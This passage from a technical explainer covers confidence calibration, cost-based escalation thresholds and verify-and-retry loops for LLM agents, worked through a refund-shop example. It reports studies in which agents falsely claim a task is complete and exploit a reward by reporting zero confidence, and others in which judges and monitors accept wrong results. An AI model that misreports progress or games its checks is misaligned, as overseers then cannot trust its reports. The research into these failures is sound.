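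A sub-agent that carries out several steps has further reasons to be overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking agents for their confidence, and all three gave figures above the agents' actual success rates, though the figures were still useful for ranking. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search systematically makes agents overconfident. If a sub-agent searches the web for a product's price and reports 0.95, that figure may partly reflect having found a price, whether or not the price is right.

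### Correcting scores with held-out data

If a score ranks well but has the wrong scale, a developer can often correct it. This takes a set of past results that people have marked as right or wrong and that the developer doesn't use for testing. Platt scaling, the method behind the corrected scores in the search table, fits two numbers, a and b, to these results:

```
x  = log(p / (1 − p))
p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·x + b)))
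```

Here p is the original score and p′ is the corrected one. For example, with a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.73 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.38. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that leaves out b. If a is positive, the correction doesn't change the order of the results or the AUC.

Recalibration therefore can't make an inaccurate tool accurate. In one test in *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026), temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a relevance classifier from 0.183 to 0.013, but its accuracy stayed at 57.1%. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* makes the general point that calibrated probabilities give reliable estimates of average loss but may be of little use for deciding single cases. The shop could use them to predict that about 30 of 200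 matches are wrong, but not to identify which ones.

Better calibration can still improve some decisions. Zhuang and colleagues used the scores to decide how many passages to return for each query. They measured the results by F1, which combines the share of returned passages that are relevant with the share of relevant passages that are returned. With Jev, always returning ten passages gave an F1 of 0.506. Using raw scores to choose the number for each query raised it to 0.618, and using corrected scores raised it only slightly further, to 0.638.

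### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction doesn't correct the score. It uses held-out data to turn the score into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The matching tool could do it like this:

1. Take 99 past complaints for which the staff know the right order.
2. Note the score that the tool gave to the right order in each case, and sort these scores from high to low.
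3. Take the 90th score as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new complaint, return every order that scores at least 0.65.

If the new complaint is the same kind as the old ones, the score of its right order is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90 and reaching the cutoff. With n past cases and an accepted error rate α, the cutoff is the score at place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

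This works with any score, including a similarity score that is not a probability. If the score doesn't separate right orders from wrong ones well, the tool has to return longer lists to keep the guarantee. Past complaints whose right order wasn't in the database have to be given a score of zero, or the guarantee won't cover those failures.

The 90% is an average over all complaints. The set might contain the right order for 95% of customers with unusual names and for 60% of those named Smith. Sets with just one order may also be right more or less than 90% of the time. If the refund agent pays without asking whenever the tool returns a single order, the shop has to measure the error rate for those cases separately.

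### When the inputs change

Both methods assume that new results resemble the held-out ones. Suppose half of the matching tool's proposals used to be right, and those scored 0.8 were right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1). The shop then starts selling through a marketplace that doesn't pass on order numbers, and only a fifth of the proposals are right. Even if right and wrong matches each have the same distribution of scores as before, which leaves the AUC unchanged, the odds at 0.8 fall to 1 to 1, so proposals with that score are now right only 50% of the time.

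Conformal prediction can fail in the same situation. If complaints from the marketplace are so short that only 75% of the right orders reach the cutoff of 0.65, the sets will contain the right order 75% of the time instead of 90%, and nothing in the tool's output will show the drop.

Huo and colleagues' correction for Whisper shows the effect in measurements. They trained it only on speech with heavy noise, and it can only lower confidence, never raise it. Positive values in the first column mean that the speech was louder than the noise:

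| Speech level relative to noise (decibels) | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| 0 to 5 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| −5 to 0 | 0.038 | 0.076 |
| −10 to −5 | 0.057 | 0.052 |
| −15 to −10 | 0.112 | 0.061 |
| −18 to −15 | 0.240 | 0.135 |

The correction nearly halved the error in the heaviest noise but doubled it in moderate noise, where Whisper's scores had been fairly accurate. A shop whose customers mostly phone from moderately noisy places would be better off without the correction, though Huo and colleagues describe the doubling as a mild degradation.

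The search correction carried over to a new year and a larger collection of passages, but less well to new subjects. On four collections that included news and research on COVID-19, it worsened Jev's average ECE from 0.175 to 0.206 and its Brier score from 0.197 to 0.214. It still made the worst errors less severe, since it reduced log loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily. These collections also used a looser definition of relevance than the data used to develop the correction, so the change of subject may not be the only cause of the worse scores.

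The correction also has to be redone when the question changes. When Zhuang and colleagues replaced TREC's detailed question with a simple choice between two levels of relevance, Jev's raw Brier score worsened from 0.213 to 0.322. Correcting for each wording separately brought the scores to 0.147 and 0.156, respectively.

The only way to find out whether a score still holds is to keep checking new results. Pan and Hou's window of 100 recent calls is useful here, but the log should record whether each result was right, not just whether the call ran, and keep a separate count for each range of scores. The shop could compare 50 randomly chosen `get_order` totals a week with the payment service's records. If 45 matched, the true rate could still be about eight percentage points higher or lower, so detecting a small change would take several weeks. A sudden fall to 30 matches would show up in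 the first week.

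## Deciding from a confidence score whether to act, check or ask

A calibrated score gives the chance that a result is wrong. To choose between acting on the result, checking it and asking a person, an agent also needs to know what an error would cost. Let c be the probability that the result is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong result, k the cost of a check, and d the share of errors that the check catches. The expected costs are:

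```
act at once        (1 − c) × L
check, then act    k + (1 − c) × (1 − d) × L
```

The check is worth its cost when the second line is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

```
(1 − c) × d × L > k        or        c < 1 − k / (d × L)
```

Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop the full $80, and a check catches 90% of wrong refunds in time to stop or reverse them. A $0.05 read-back is worth its cost whenever the confidence score c is below about 0.999, which is almost always. A $4 human review is worth its cost only when c is below about 0.944.

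If the matching tool reports 0.95, a $4 review appears to save only $3.60 on average, so the agent skips it. But if the tool's matches are right only 80% of the time, the review would have saved $14.40, and skipping it loses the shop about $10.40 per refund. If the tool instead reports 0.80 when its matches are right 95% of the time, the shop pays $4 for a review that saves $3.60, a loss of $0.40. An unnecessary review wastes at most $4, while skipping a necessary one can lose up to $68.

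*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves two results for the case where the person always gives the right answer (d = 1). With calibrated scores, exactly one threshold, here 1 − 4/80 = 0.95, minimises the expected cost. If the scores are consistently too high or too low, the expected cost rises with the size of the bias.

### What the formula omits

Checks also reject good results. If a check rejects a share f of right results and each false alarm costs F, the condition becomes:

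```
(1 − c) × d × L > k + c × f × F
```

If the false alarm rate is 5% and each false alarm costs $10, the threshold for human review falls only from 0.944 to 0.938. The threshold for the read-back falls from 0.999 to 0.992, because false alarms add, on average, about ten times the cost of the read-back. Cheap checks are therefore worth running on everything only if they rarely raise false alarms.

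Checking also delays the result, which can make it less valuable. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) models this with an agent looking for a prize in one of several boxes. Each box the agent opens to check multiplies the final reward by a factor γ below 1, so the agent should commit to a box once the probability that it holds the prize exceeds γ. If waiting for a check reduces a result's value by 5%, the agent should act without checking when its confidence is above 0.95. A reviewer's time is also limited. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), several tasks compete for one person's attention, and the policy must choose which question that person answers. When the reviewer is busy, the real cost of a review can be well above $4.

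The share d depends on the kind of error. `list_refunds` can reveal a duplicate payment, but not that the agent based the $50 refund on a stale record. For that error, d is 0, so the read-back isn't worth five cents.

The formula also assigns no cost to a caught error, although the agent then has to do something else. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a cost for declining to act. Suppose declining a refund costs the shop $20 in goodwill, a match is wrong with probability 0.2, and a nearly free check gives the right verdict 90% of the time. After a warning, the match is wrong with probability 0.69, so paying a refund below about $29 still costs less on average than declining it. After a confirmation, that probability is 0.027, so declining a refund above about $740 still costs less on average than paying it. The check has value only for refunds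 between those amounts, because outside them it can't change the decision.

### Why one threshold does not fit every action

The threshold depends on L, so it changes with the size of the refund. With the same two checks and d = 0.9, the thresholds are:

| Refund | Read-back pays if c is below | Human review pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 0.993 | 0.444 |
| $80 | 0.9993 | 0.944 |
| $800 | 0.99993 | 0.994 |

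Now suppose the shop uses 0.7, Pan and Hou's cutoff for disambiguation, and sends every match below it to a person. An $80 refund at 0.75 would go through unchecked, which would cost $14 more on average than reviewing it. An $8 refund at 0.65 would get a review that costs $1.48 more than it saves, and no other single cutoff would suit both refunds.

Wang and colleagues make the same argument with a delivery address that an agent saved sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use it for printed documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable, even though the confidence score is the same in both cases. They built a gate that calculates whether a check could change the decision. When they varied only the size of the loss, it checked 0% of low-loss cases, 16% of medium-loss cases and 63% of high-loss cases. It let no harmful action through in the high-loss group, compared with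 64% for a version that ignored the loss.

In a larger simulated test, the gate spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same inputs, and neither let a harmful action through. The test was deliberately hard, and an agent that always went ahead did harm in 67% of cases. In a second environment, the gate spent 21% less but let harmful actions through in 7.9% of cases, and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks (28.0% against 30.5%).

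The same calculation works with more than two choices. In *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a robot can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The robot loses 1 point for asking an unnecessary question, and it loses 5 points for executing an ambiguous instruction, 3 for an impossible one and 20 for an unsafe one. Asking about an impossible or unsafe instruction also carries a small penalty. With these penalties, if an instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot should execute it only if the probability that it is clear exceeds 5/6. The threshold is 2/3 if the instruction is either clear or impossible, and 18/19 if it is either clear or unsafe.

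Derner tested the gate on written instructions with three small models. On household tasks, the average penalty per instruction was 0.28 points with the gate, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for an unguarded agent and two kinds of prompt, and the gated agent executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. The gate needed eleven model outputs per decision instead of one. In new settings, its penalty was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons, though never significantly higher.

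Some systems set the threshold to achieve a chosen success rate instead of basing it on the harm an error would do. KnowNo, a robot planner described in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026), uses conformal prediction to narrow its options to a set that contains the right action with a probability the user chooses. It acts if only one option remains and otherwise asks for help. This works well if all errors do about the same harm, but a refund agent would need a different success rate for an $8 refund than for an $800 one.

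### The thresholds that models use by default

If nobody calculates a threshold, when an agent asks for help depends on the model it uses. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The estimated accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B the estimate was above 100%, meaning that its fitted escalation rate stayed above half at every possible accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted these values, so replacing one model with another may unintentionally change how often the agent asks for help.

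Telling the model the costs helps mainly if it also reasons. When an error cost four times as much as escalating, the right threshold was 75%. These are the percentages of right decisions:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Costs stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Both | 78.8 | 87.1 |

After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B made almost no mistakes, even on a kind of task it hadn't trained on. But the prompt stated the accuracy, so the model only had to read a number and do some arithmetic. Without that number, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. A harness can do the arithmetic in one line of code, so the harder problem is getting a reliable value of c.

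### How search and code change an agent's confidence

Many tools return no usable score, so the agent has to form its own confidence from what they return. *The Confidence Dichotomy* measured how tools affect that confidence in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model answered general-knowledge questions from NQ and HotpotQA with a search tool, and mathematics problems from AIME and MATH-500 with a code interpreter. It worked without a tool, with a tool and instructions, and after reinforcement learning that taught it to use the tool. The table gives its average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three conditions, so lower is better:

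| Test | Tool | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while using code made it less confident in them. Training the model to use each tool strengthened these effects and raised accuracy, from 34.3% to 43.1% on NQ with search and from 4.4% to 18.2% on AIME 2024 with code. The trained search agent was therefore more accurate but also more confident when it was wrong.

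The paper's explanation is that a search nearly always returns something and the agent treats any text it finds as support, whereas code can crash, which shows the agent that something is wrong. This is plausible but untested, and the subject changed along with the type of tool, so the tool may not be the cause. The code agent was still badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.87 on the AIME 2024 problems it got wrong. `get_order` is like a search in that it returns a well-formed record whether or not the record is current.

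A different reward can reduce the problem. The researchers had the agent state a confidence q with each answer and tried this reward, in which β₁ and β₂ are positive weights:

```
right answer:   1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
wrong answer:   −β₂ × q²
```

Under this reward, any right answer earns more than any wrong one, and the agent gains by being confident only when it is right. On NQ, the reward reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 0.528 to 0.303, while accuracy rose slightly to 45.5%. A simpler reward, based on the Brier score, reduced the error to 0.091 but cut accuracy to 22.3%, because the agent can avoid penalties by giving up and reporting zero confidence in a wrong answer. Calibration improved similarly in two other models, but all three had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the tests used short answers that are easy to grade.

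### Early confidence in a long task

An agent could save time and money if low confidence early in a task predicted failure. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Last Step Matters* on hard research questions that took 14 to 32 steps on average. Five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, searched the web and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with every tool call.

At the end of a run, the stated confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal tested had an AUC above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Combining several signals didn't help. The halfway confidence scores were also far too high, averaging 77% when only 31% of runs succeeded.

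Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching, 87% of runs contained a phrase such as "let me try a different approach", and the average run contained 8.5 of them. An agent's confidence in a search it later abandons does little to predict whether its final answer is right. The question may also contribute, because in the main experiment the researchers asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, not how likely the task was to succeed. But the pattern was the same when they asked one model whether its current path would lead to the right answer.

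Early confidence was more useful in coding tasks, where earlier actions change files and limit what the agent can do next. Three models' confidence scores had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through these tasks. In one set of research runs, a separate model that tracked repeated failed searches had a halfway AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence.

For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish, then restarting it if its final confidence is low. This gave more right answers than making the agent reflect whenever its confidence dropped during the run, with a similar number of steps. A refund agent can do this while it only reads records. But restarting after it has called `issue_refund` could pay the customer again, so it has to check the match before the payment, without waiting for a reliable final score.

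### Whether agents know how far they have got

Many frameworks use the model's own report of its progress to decide whether to continue the loop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested such reports in simulated customer support for a telephone company. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers replayed each conversation in a fresh copy of the environment to find the stage the task had actually reached.

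Four of the eleven models that ran the full test usually left out the label. The models that gave it made errors at different stages. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, without visible reasoning, were right at 91% to 99% of checkpoints before they acted and 87% to 89% after they finished, but only 6% to 12% in between. Most of their wrong labels named a stage they had already passed. GPT-6 Astra was right at every checkpoint in the middle of a task but only 48% after completion, where it reported an earlier stage. Its figures ignore a formatting error that would have made a strict program reject all its labels. Some of the errors after completion may reflect different readings of "completed", for example when the agent had handed the customer to a person.

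In the refund shop, an agent that reports "ready to act" after paying may prompt the harness to let it pay again, and one that reports completion too early may leave the customer without a refund. How often agents falsely report completion also depends on the situation. In a set of scripted tasks, the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of false completion reports rose from 6% to 64%, although the task was no closer to being done. The researchers recommend comparing a report with the state of the task wherever a program can read that state. For the refund agent, this is the read-back with `list_refunds`.

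### How uncertainty builds up over steps

A task can fail even if every step looks fairly safe. For a chain of n steps that each go wrong with probability q, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the probability that all of them are right as:

```
P(all right) = (1 − q)ⁿ
```

This assumes that the steps fail independently and at the same rate. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, the probability that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For the whole task to reach 0.95, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Under the cost rule, a $4 review of the $80 refund isn't worthwhile at 0.95, but at 0.60 it saves $28.80. An agent that looks only at the score of its last step may therefore skip a review worth seven times its cost.

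Steps are seldom independent. The stale $50 total made three steps of the refund run fail together, so multiplying their separate success rates would count one cause three times. If we don't know how errors are related, the probability that ten steps all succeed, when each has a 0.95 chance, can be anywhere from 0.50, if no two errors occur in the same run, to 0.95, if all the errors occur in the same runs. Multiplying also assumes that one wrong step ruins the task, but a research agent can abandon a bad search and still find the answer.

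When the error rate is high, errors can cluster within a run even if they are independent. In the telephone-company test, the three models that did worst got every mid-task report wrong in 44% to 67% of runs with at least two such reports. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were wrong about nine times in ten, and six independent reports with that error rate would all be wrong in 53% of runs. A better test of dependence is to compare how often a step fails after a right step and after a wrong one.

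Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, proposes a way to carry confidence from step to step that reacts to what tools return. A wrong call can produce a misleading result, which then makes the next step look more certain than it is. To limit this, Mao would discount earlier confidence when the tool's return contradicts what the model expected:

```
confidence now = δ × raw confidence + (1 − δ) × previous confidence × γ
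```

The raw confidence comes from the probabilities of the words in the model's current reasoning, and δ sets its weight. Before each call, the method estimates the probability that the model assigns to each kind of return, such as a success, an error or an empty result. If exactly one kind occurs, γ equals the probability assigned to that kind. With δ = 0.4 and both confidences at 0.9, the new confidence is 0.85 after a return that was assigned a 90% probability and 0.41 after one that was assigned 10%.

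Mao has not yet tested this proposed discount on agents. The earlier method it extends had a calibration error of 3.6% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 10.1% for the next best method, but those problems involved no tools. The discount also applies to any surprise, so an agent that expected an error and got a valid record would lose confidence too. Because the discount compares only broad kinds of return, the stale $50 record would count as an expected success and barely reduce the agent's confidence.

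## How far checking and retrying can raise accuracy

An agent whose confidence is unreliable can still have a check accept or reject each result, and try again after a rejection:

```
for n = 1, 2, ..., N:
    generate a new result
    if the check accepts it:    return it
hand over
```

Each round of checking and retrying, unlike a retry after an outage, produces a new result, such as a new plan for the refund on order 1042. The loop has to end before the agent pays anyone.

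How often the accepted result is right depends on three numbers. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, t the share of right results that the check accepts, and f the share of wrong results that it accepts. An attempt is right and accepted with probability p × t, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p) × f. The loop returns a result only in these two cases, so among accepted results:

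```
share right = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)
```

The check multiplies the odds that a result is right, p / (1 − p), by t / f. If the check accepts right and wrong results equally often, t / f is 1 and the odds stay the same, however many times the loop runs.

### The judge in Gecko

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, describe a system that runs this loop on simulated tools. A language model plans a series of calls, and Gecko processes each attempt in four steps:

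1. Fixed rules compare each call with the tool's schema, and a helper model judges whether the arguments make sense.
2. The helper model writes a plausible response, so that no real tool has to run.
3. It updates a written description of the state of the task, such as how many items are in a basket.
4. A judge model turns the user's request into a checklist and compares it with the calls, the responses and the state.

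If the judge rejects the attempt, the planner receives the unmet items and starts again from the original state, up to three times. If the judge accepts it, the agent receives the plan as guidance and carries out the task with the real tools.

Zhang and colleagues tested the judge on GPT-4o's solutions to multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a tool-calling benchmark with its own evaluator. When the solutions had run on real tools, the judge recognised 96.7% of the successes and 87.5% of the failures, so t = 0.967 and f = 0.125. With simulated tools, as in the actual loop, t fell to 0.913 and f stayed the same. The lower t reduces the shares below by about one point.

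If half of all attempted plans are right, about 89% of the plans the judge accepts are right. If only a tenth of attempted plans are right, that share falls to about 46%. In the second case, 1,000 attempts would include 100 right plans and 900 wrong ones, and the judge would accept about 97 of the right ones and 113 of the wrong ones. So a judge that usually judges both kinds correctly can still accept more wrong plans than right ones.

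Accepting more right results would barely help. Even if the judge accepted all of them (t = 1), the share of accepted results that are right would rise only to 47% at p = 0.1. To reach 95%, the judge would have to accept fewer than 0.6% of wrong results instead of 12.5%.

### What more attempts change

Further attempts make it more likely that the check accepts something, but if they are independent, they don't change the share that is right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance that the loop returns a right result within N attempts:

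```
P(right result) = share right × (1 − (1 − s)^N)      s = p × t + (1 − p) × f
```

Here s is the chance that the check accepts a single attempt. With Gecko's judge and p = 0.1, the outcomes are:

| Attempts allowed | Nothing accepted | Right result | Wrong result | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 10% | 11% | 46% |
| 3 | 49% | 23% | 27% | 46% |
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| 30 | 0% | 46% | 54% | 46% |

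If the refund agent gets one attempt, it hands 79% of these cases to a person and makes a wrong refund in 11%. With 30 attempts, it issues refunds instead of handing cases over almost every time, and it makes a wrong refund in 54% of cases.

In practice, the share of accepted plans that are right usually falls with more attempts, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the complaints are easy (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.1). After one attempt, 89% of accepted plans are right. After ten, the loop has accepted a plan for nearly every easy complaint and most of the hard ones, and only 74% of accepted plans are right. Accepted right plans rise from 48% to 70% of all complaints, while accepted wrong plans rise from 6% to 25%. If a wrong refund costs four times what a right one is worth, one attempt is the best choice, and allowing ten is worse than not using the loop at all.

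Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming tasks. They used each benchmark's ordinary unit tests to check the programs, and a larger, hidden set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The rate of wrong programs that passed rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early and the hard ones remained. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, a difference Stroebl and colleagues could not explain. With the same four-to-one cost ratio, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though the attempts cost nothing.

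They also found a ceiling for weak models. If a weak model's programs that pass the tests are right less often than a strong model's first attempts, no number of attempts will close the gap. The exact limits don't carry over to current agents, because the models are now old and people wrote the tests, but the formula still implies a ceiling whenever f is above zero.

Iyengar extended this work using published results from 26 models and 175 agent systems. Llama 3 8B averaged a 27% solve rate on problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The measured solve rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The right answer also has to be picked out from the attempts. With many more attempts, 98% of the problems had at least one right answer, but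 the accuracy of choosing the most common answer stayed near 43%.

Stroebl and colleagues found that fewer of a strong model's passing programs are wrong, while Iyengar found that more of its wrong programs pass. These findings can both be true because the first is a share of passing programs and the second is f, a share of wrong programs. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes are harder to detect. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while f doubles to 0.25, the share of accepted results that are right still rises from 89% to 97%. Because f can change with the model, a developer who upgrades should measure it again.

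Iyengar recommends running a small pilot with labelled results to decide how to divide a budget between attempts and checks. A planner that used such pilots came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight on every problem tested. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of it on at least one problem.

A real loop can fall well short of the simple formula, as Gecko's own results show. On the multi-turn BFCL tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time alone and 72% with Gecko. The formula gives about 90% for four attempts with the judge's measured rates, assuming the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard. Unequal difficulty probably explains much of the shortfall, and the agent can also go wrong when it carries out an accepted plan with real tools. Gecko still did better than a majority vote among five attempts,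 which succeeded 66% of the time. On a set of simple tasks, three retries raised accuracy from 92.25% to 96.50% but more than doubled the time and cost. Most of the gain came from the first retry.

### What each kind of check can see

The value of f depends mainly on what information a check compares:

| Check | What it compares | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | A call with a description of permitted calls | An amount of "eighty dollars" | $8 instead of $80 |
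| Tests | A program's output with the expected output for chosen inputs | A refund script that fails on an ordinary order | The same script failing on a discounted order that no test includes |
| State comparison | The records after a call with the required state | A missing or second refund | A required amount that is itself wrong |
| Recomputation | A result with a new calculation from the same data | Item prices added up wrongly | A stale item price |
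| Model as judge | The request, the calls and their results with one another | A refund that breaks a rule written in prose | A mistake that reads plausibly |

In a test on simple BFCL calls, the schema rules in Gecko's first step caught every error of form. The helper model in that step caught between 63% and 71% of errors of meaning, such as a company's name where the tool needs its stock symbol. The step rejected no correct arguments.

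Tests can miss an error because none of their inputs reveals it. In an example from Stroebl and colleagues, a model had to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model's function also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

State comparison is the strictest of these checks if someone knows what the final state should be. τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, compares the final database with one that its designers prepared for each task. A live agent has no prepared database to compare against, so the shop has to derive the required state from its records and refund rules.

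A small model can use recomputation to check work it can't reliably judge by reading. *T1* (2025) adds such tool-based checks for small language models and proves, for a simplified case with two equally likely answers, that filtering out more wrong answers makes the best of several attempts more accurate. A model used as a judge can take in the most information, but it can also be the least dependable check, like the monitor that vetoed almost as many right answers as wrong ones.

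A check can also fail by rejecting everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that models had written to check agents' work. Between 88% and 96% of wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every result for their task. In one batch, about a third of the 222 programs did this. Such a check accepts no wrong results, but the loop uses up all its attempts and then hands the task over. Developers can catch most of these programs by running each one on one result they know is right.

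### Choosing a call by predicting its outcome

Gecko needs a simulator outside the agent. *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents* (Guo, Domingues and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, DyMo (dynamics modelling), that instead trains the agent's model to predict the outcomes of its calls. DyMo adds records of past calls and their outcomes to the training data. In "self-verification sampling", the trained model then writes several candidate calls, predicts the outcome of each, and sends only the one it rates most likely to succeed.

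They tested this on single-turn BFCL tasks with a small model from Cohere. In one version, the model could refuse a request if no candidate had a predicted chance of success above 0.92. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 64, refusals fell from 23.8% to 13.3% of requests, while the share of the model's calls that were correct stayed at about 94.5%. Correct calls therefore rose from about 72% to 82% of all requests, and wrong calls from 4.2% to 4.8%. As in the formula, more results were accepted and the same share of them were correct.

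The 94.5% accuracy comes more from the model's ability than from the check. Without sampling, the model was right about 88% of the time. Together with the refusal rate, this implies that the check accepts roughly 80% of correct calls and a third of wrong ones. If the model were right only 10% of the time (p = 0.1), only about a fifth of the calls the same check accepted would be correct.

Guo and colleagues also report that, after reinforcement learning, the model recognised fewer than half of its wrong calls. They attribute this to most calls succeeding during training, which left the model few failures to learn from. The low detection rate means that the model accepted too many wrong calls, although they describe the result as too many refusals of right calls.

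Sampling also made the model more consistent. When it attempted every task eight times, it succeeded all eight times on 75.6% of tasks without sampling and on 86.1% with eight candidates per attempt. Even 75.6% is far above the 35% expected if attempts were independent, which again shows that failures concentrate in particular tasks.

### A reviewer that sends calls back

*Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) puts a second model between the agent and its tools. This reviewer reads each proposed call before the harness runs it, and either approves the call or explains what is wrong. The agent then revises any rejected call, for up to five rounds. The agent in all experiments was GPT-4o.

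With o3-mini as the reviewer, feedback corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors on BFCL and turned 11.7% of its correct calls into errors, a ratio of about three to one. Ta and colleagues also define both percentages as shares of all test cases, and because the two definitions conflict, the percentages can't be combined into a net gain.

A reviewer can lower an agent's accuracy even if it corrects errors at three times the rate at which it spoils correct calls. Suppose a reviewer corrects 36% of errors and spoils 12% of correct calls. If the agent is right 90% of the time, then out of 100 calls the reviewer corrects 3.6 and spoils 10.8. This reviewer helps only if the agent is right less than 75% of the time. As an agent becomes more accurate, its reviewer must spoil a smaller share of correct calls to be of any help.

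The change in final accuracy is therefore a better measure. On BFCL tasks that needed a tool, accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.5% with GPT-5 mini as the reviewer and an automatically improved prompt. On tasks where no tool was suitable, it rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. On τ²-bench, GPT-4o reviewed its own model's calls, with these success rates:

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
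| Agent alone | 42.0% | 62.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% |
| With reviewer | 40.7% | 62.6% | 64.0% | 55.8% |

The whole gain comes from telecom, so the average is a poor guide to how a reviewer would affect a retail agent like the refund agent. A review prompt written specifically for τ²-bench lowered the average to 52.9%. Tasks also took 2.4 times as long on average with the reviewer.

### When the check shares the agent's mistake

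The formula works with a single value of f only if that value describes the errors the agent actually makes. A check that relies on the same false information as the agent accepts almost every error that information causes. In the refund example, a judge that reads the same stale $50 record as the agent has an f close to 1, so the refund would still be $50 after any number of rounds.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, created such errors on purpose by adding one misleading sentence to programming tasks without changing what a correct program had to do. A model wrote 64 programs for each task, and a selector chose one of them using tests that a model had written from the same description. The researchers counted a "trap" whenever at least one of the 64 programs was right but the selector chose a wrong one.

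The misleading sentence increased the share of trapped tasks in all eleven model-benchmark combinations, by 0.4 to 8.4 percentage points. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on HumanEval+, the share rose from 4.7% to 12.0%. The share of that model's tests that could expose the false premise fell by 18.9 points. A true but irrelevant sentence had little effect, so the false content caused the increase, not just the longer prompt.

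The best evidence for a shared blind spot comes from another experiment, in which He and colleagues kept the programs the same and removed the false sentence only from the prompt used to write the tests. This reduced the number of traps for all three models.

Models also seem to be poor at catching their own errors even without a planted premise. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a mistaken check were 56 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones. At that ratio, a model that rejects 5% of its right answers would accept about 75% of its wrong ones. If half its answers were right before the check, only 56% of those it accepted would be right.

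Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Two independent checks as good as Gecko's judge would raise the share at p = 0.1 from 46% to 87%. But Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

A majority vote can even lower the share of accepted results that are right. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of accepting each result in a fifth of the wrong ones and always rejects the rest, so f = 0.12. As the number of votes grows, the majority accepts nearly all of that fifth, and f approaches 0.20. With Gecko's t and p = 0.5, the share that are right falls from 89% to 83%. Iyengar proves that voting lowers this share whenever it increases f by a larger factor than it increases t, and found that real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

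### When the agent learns to satisfy the check

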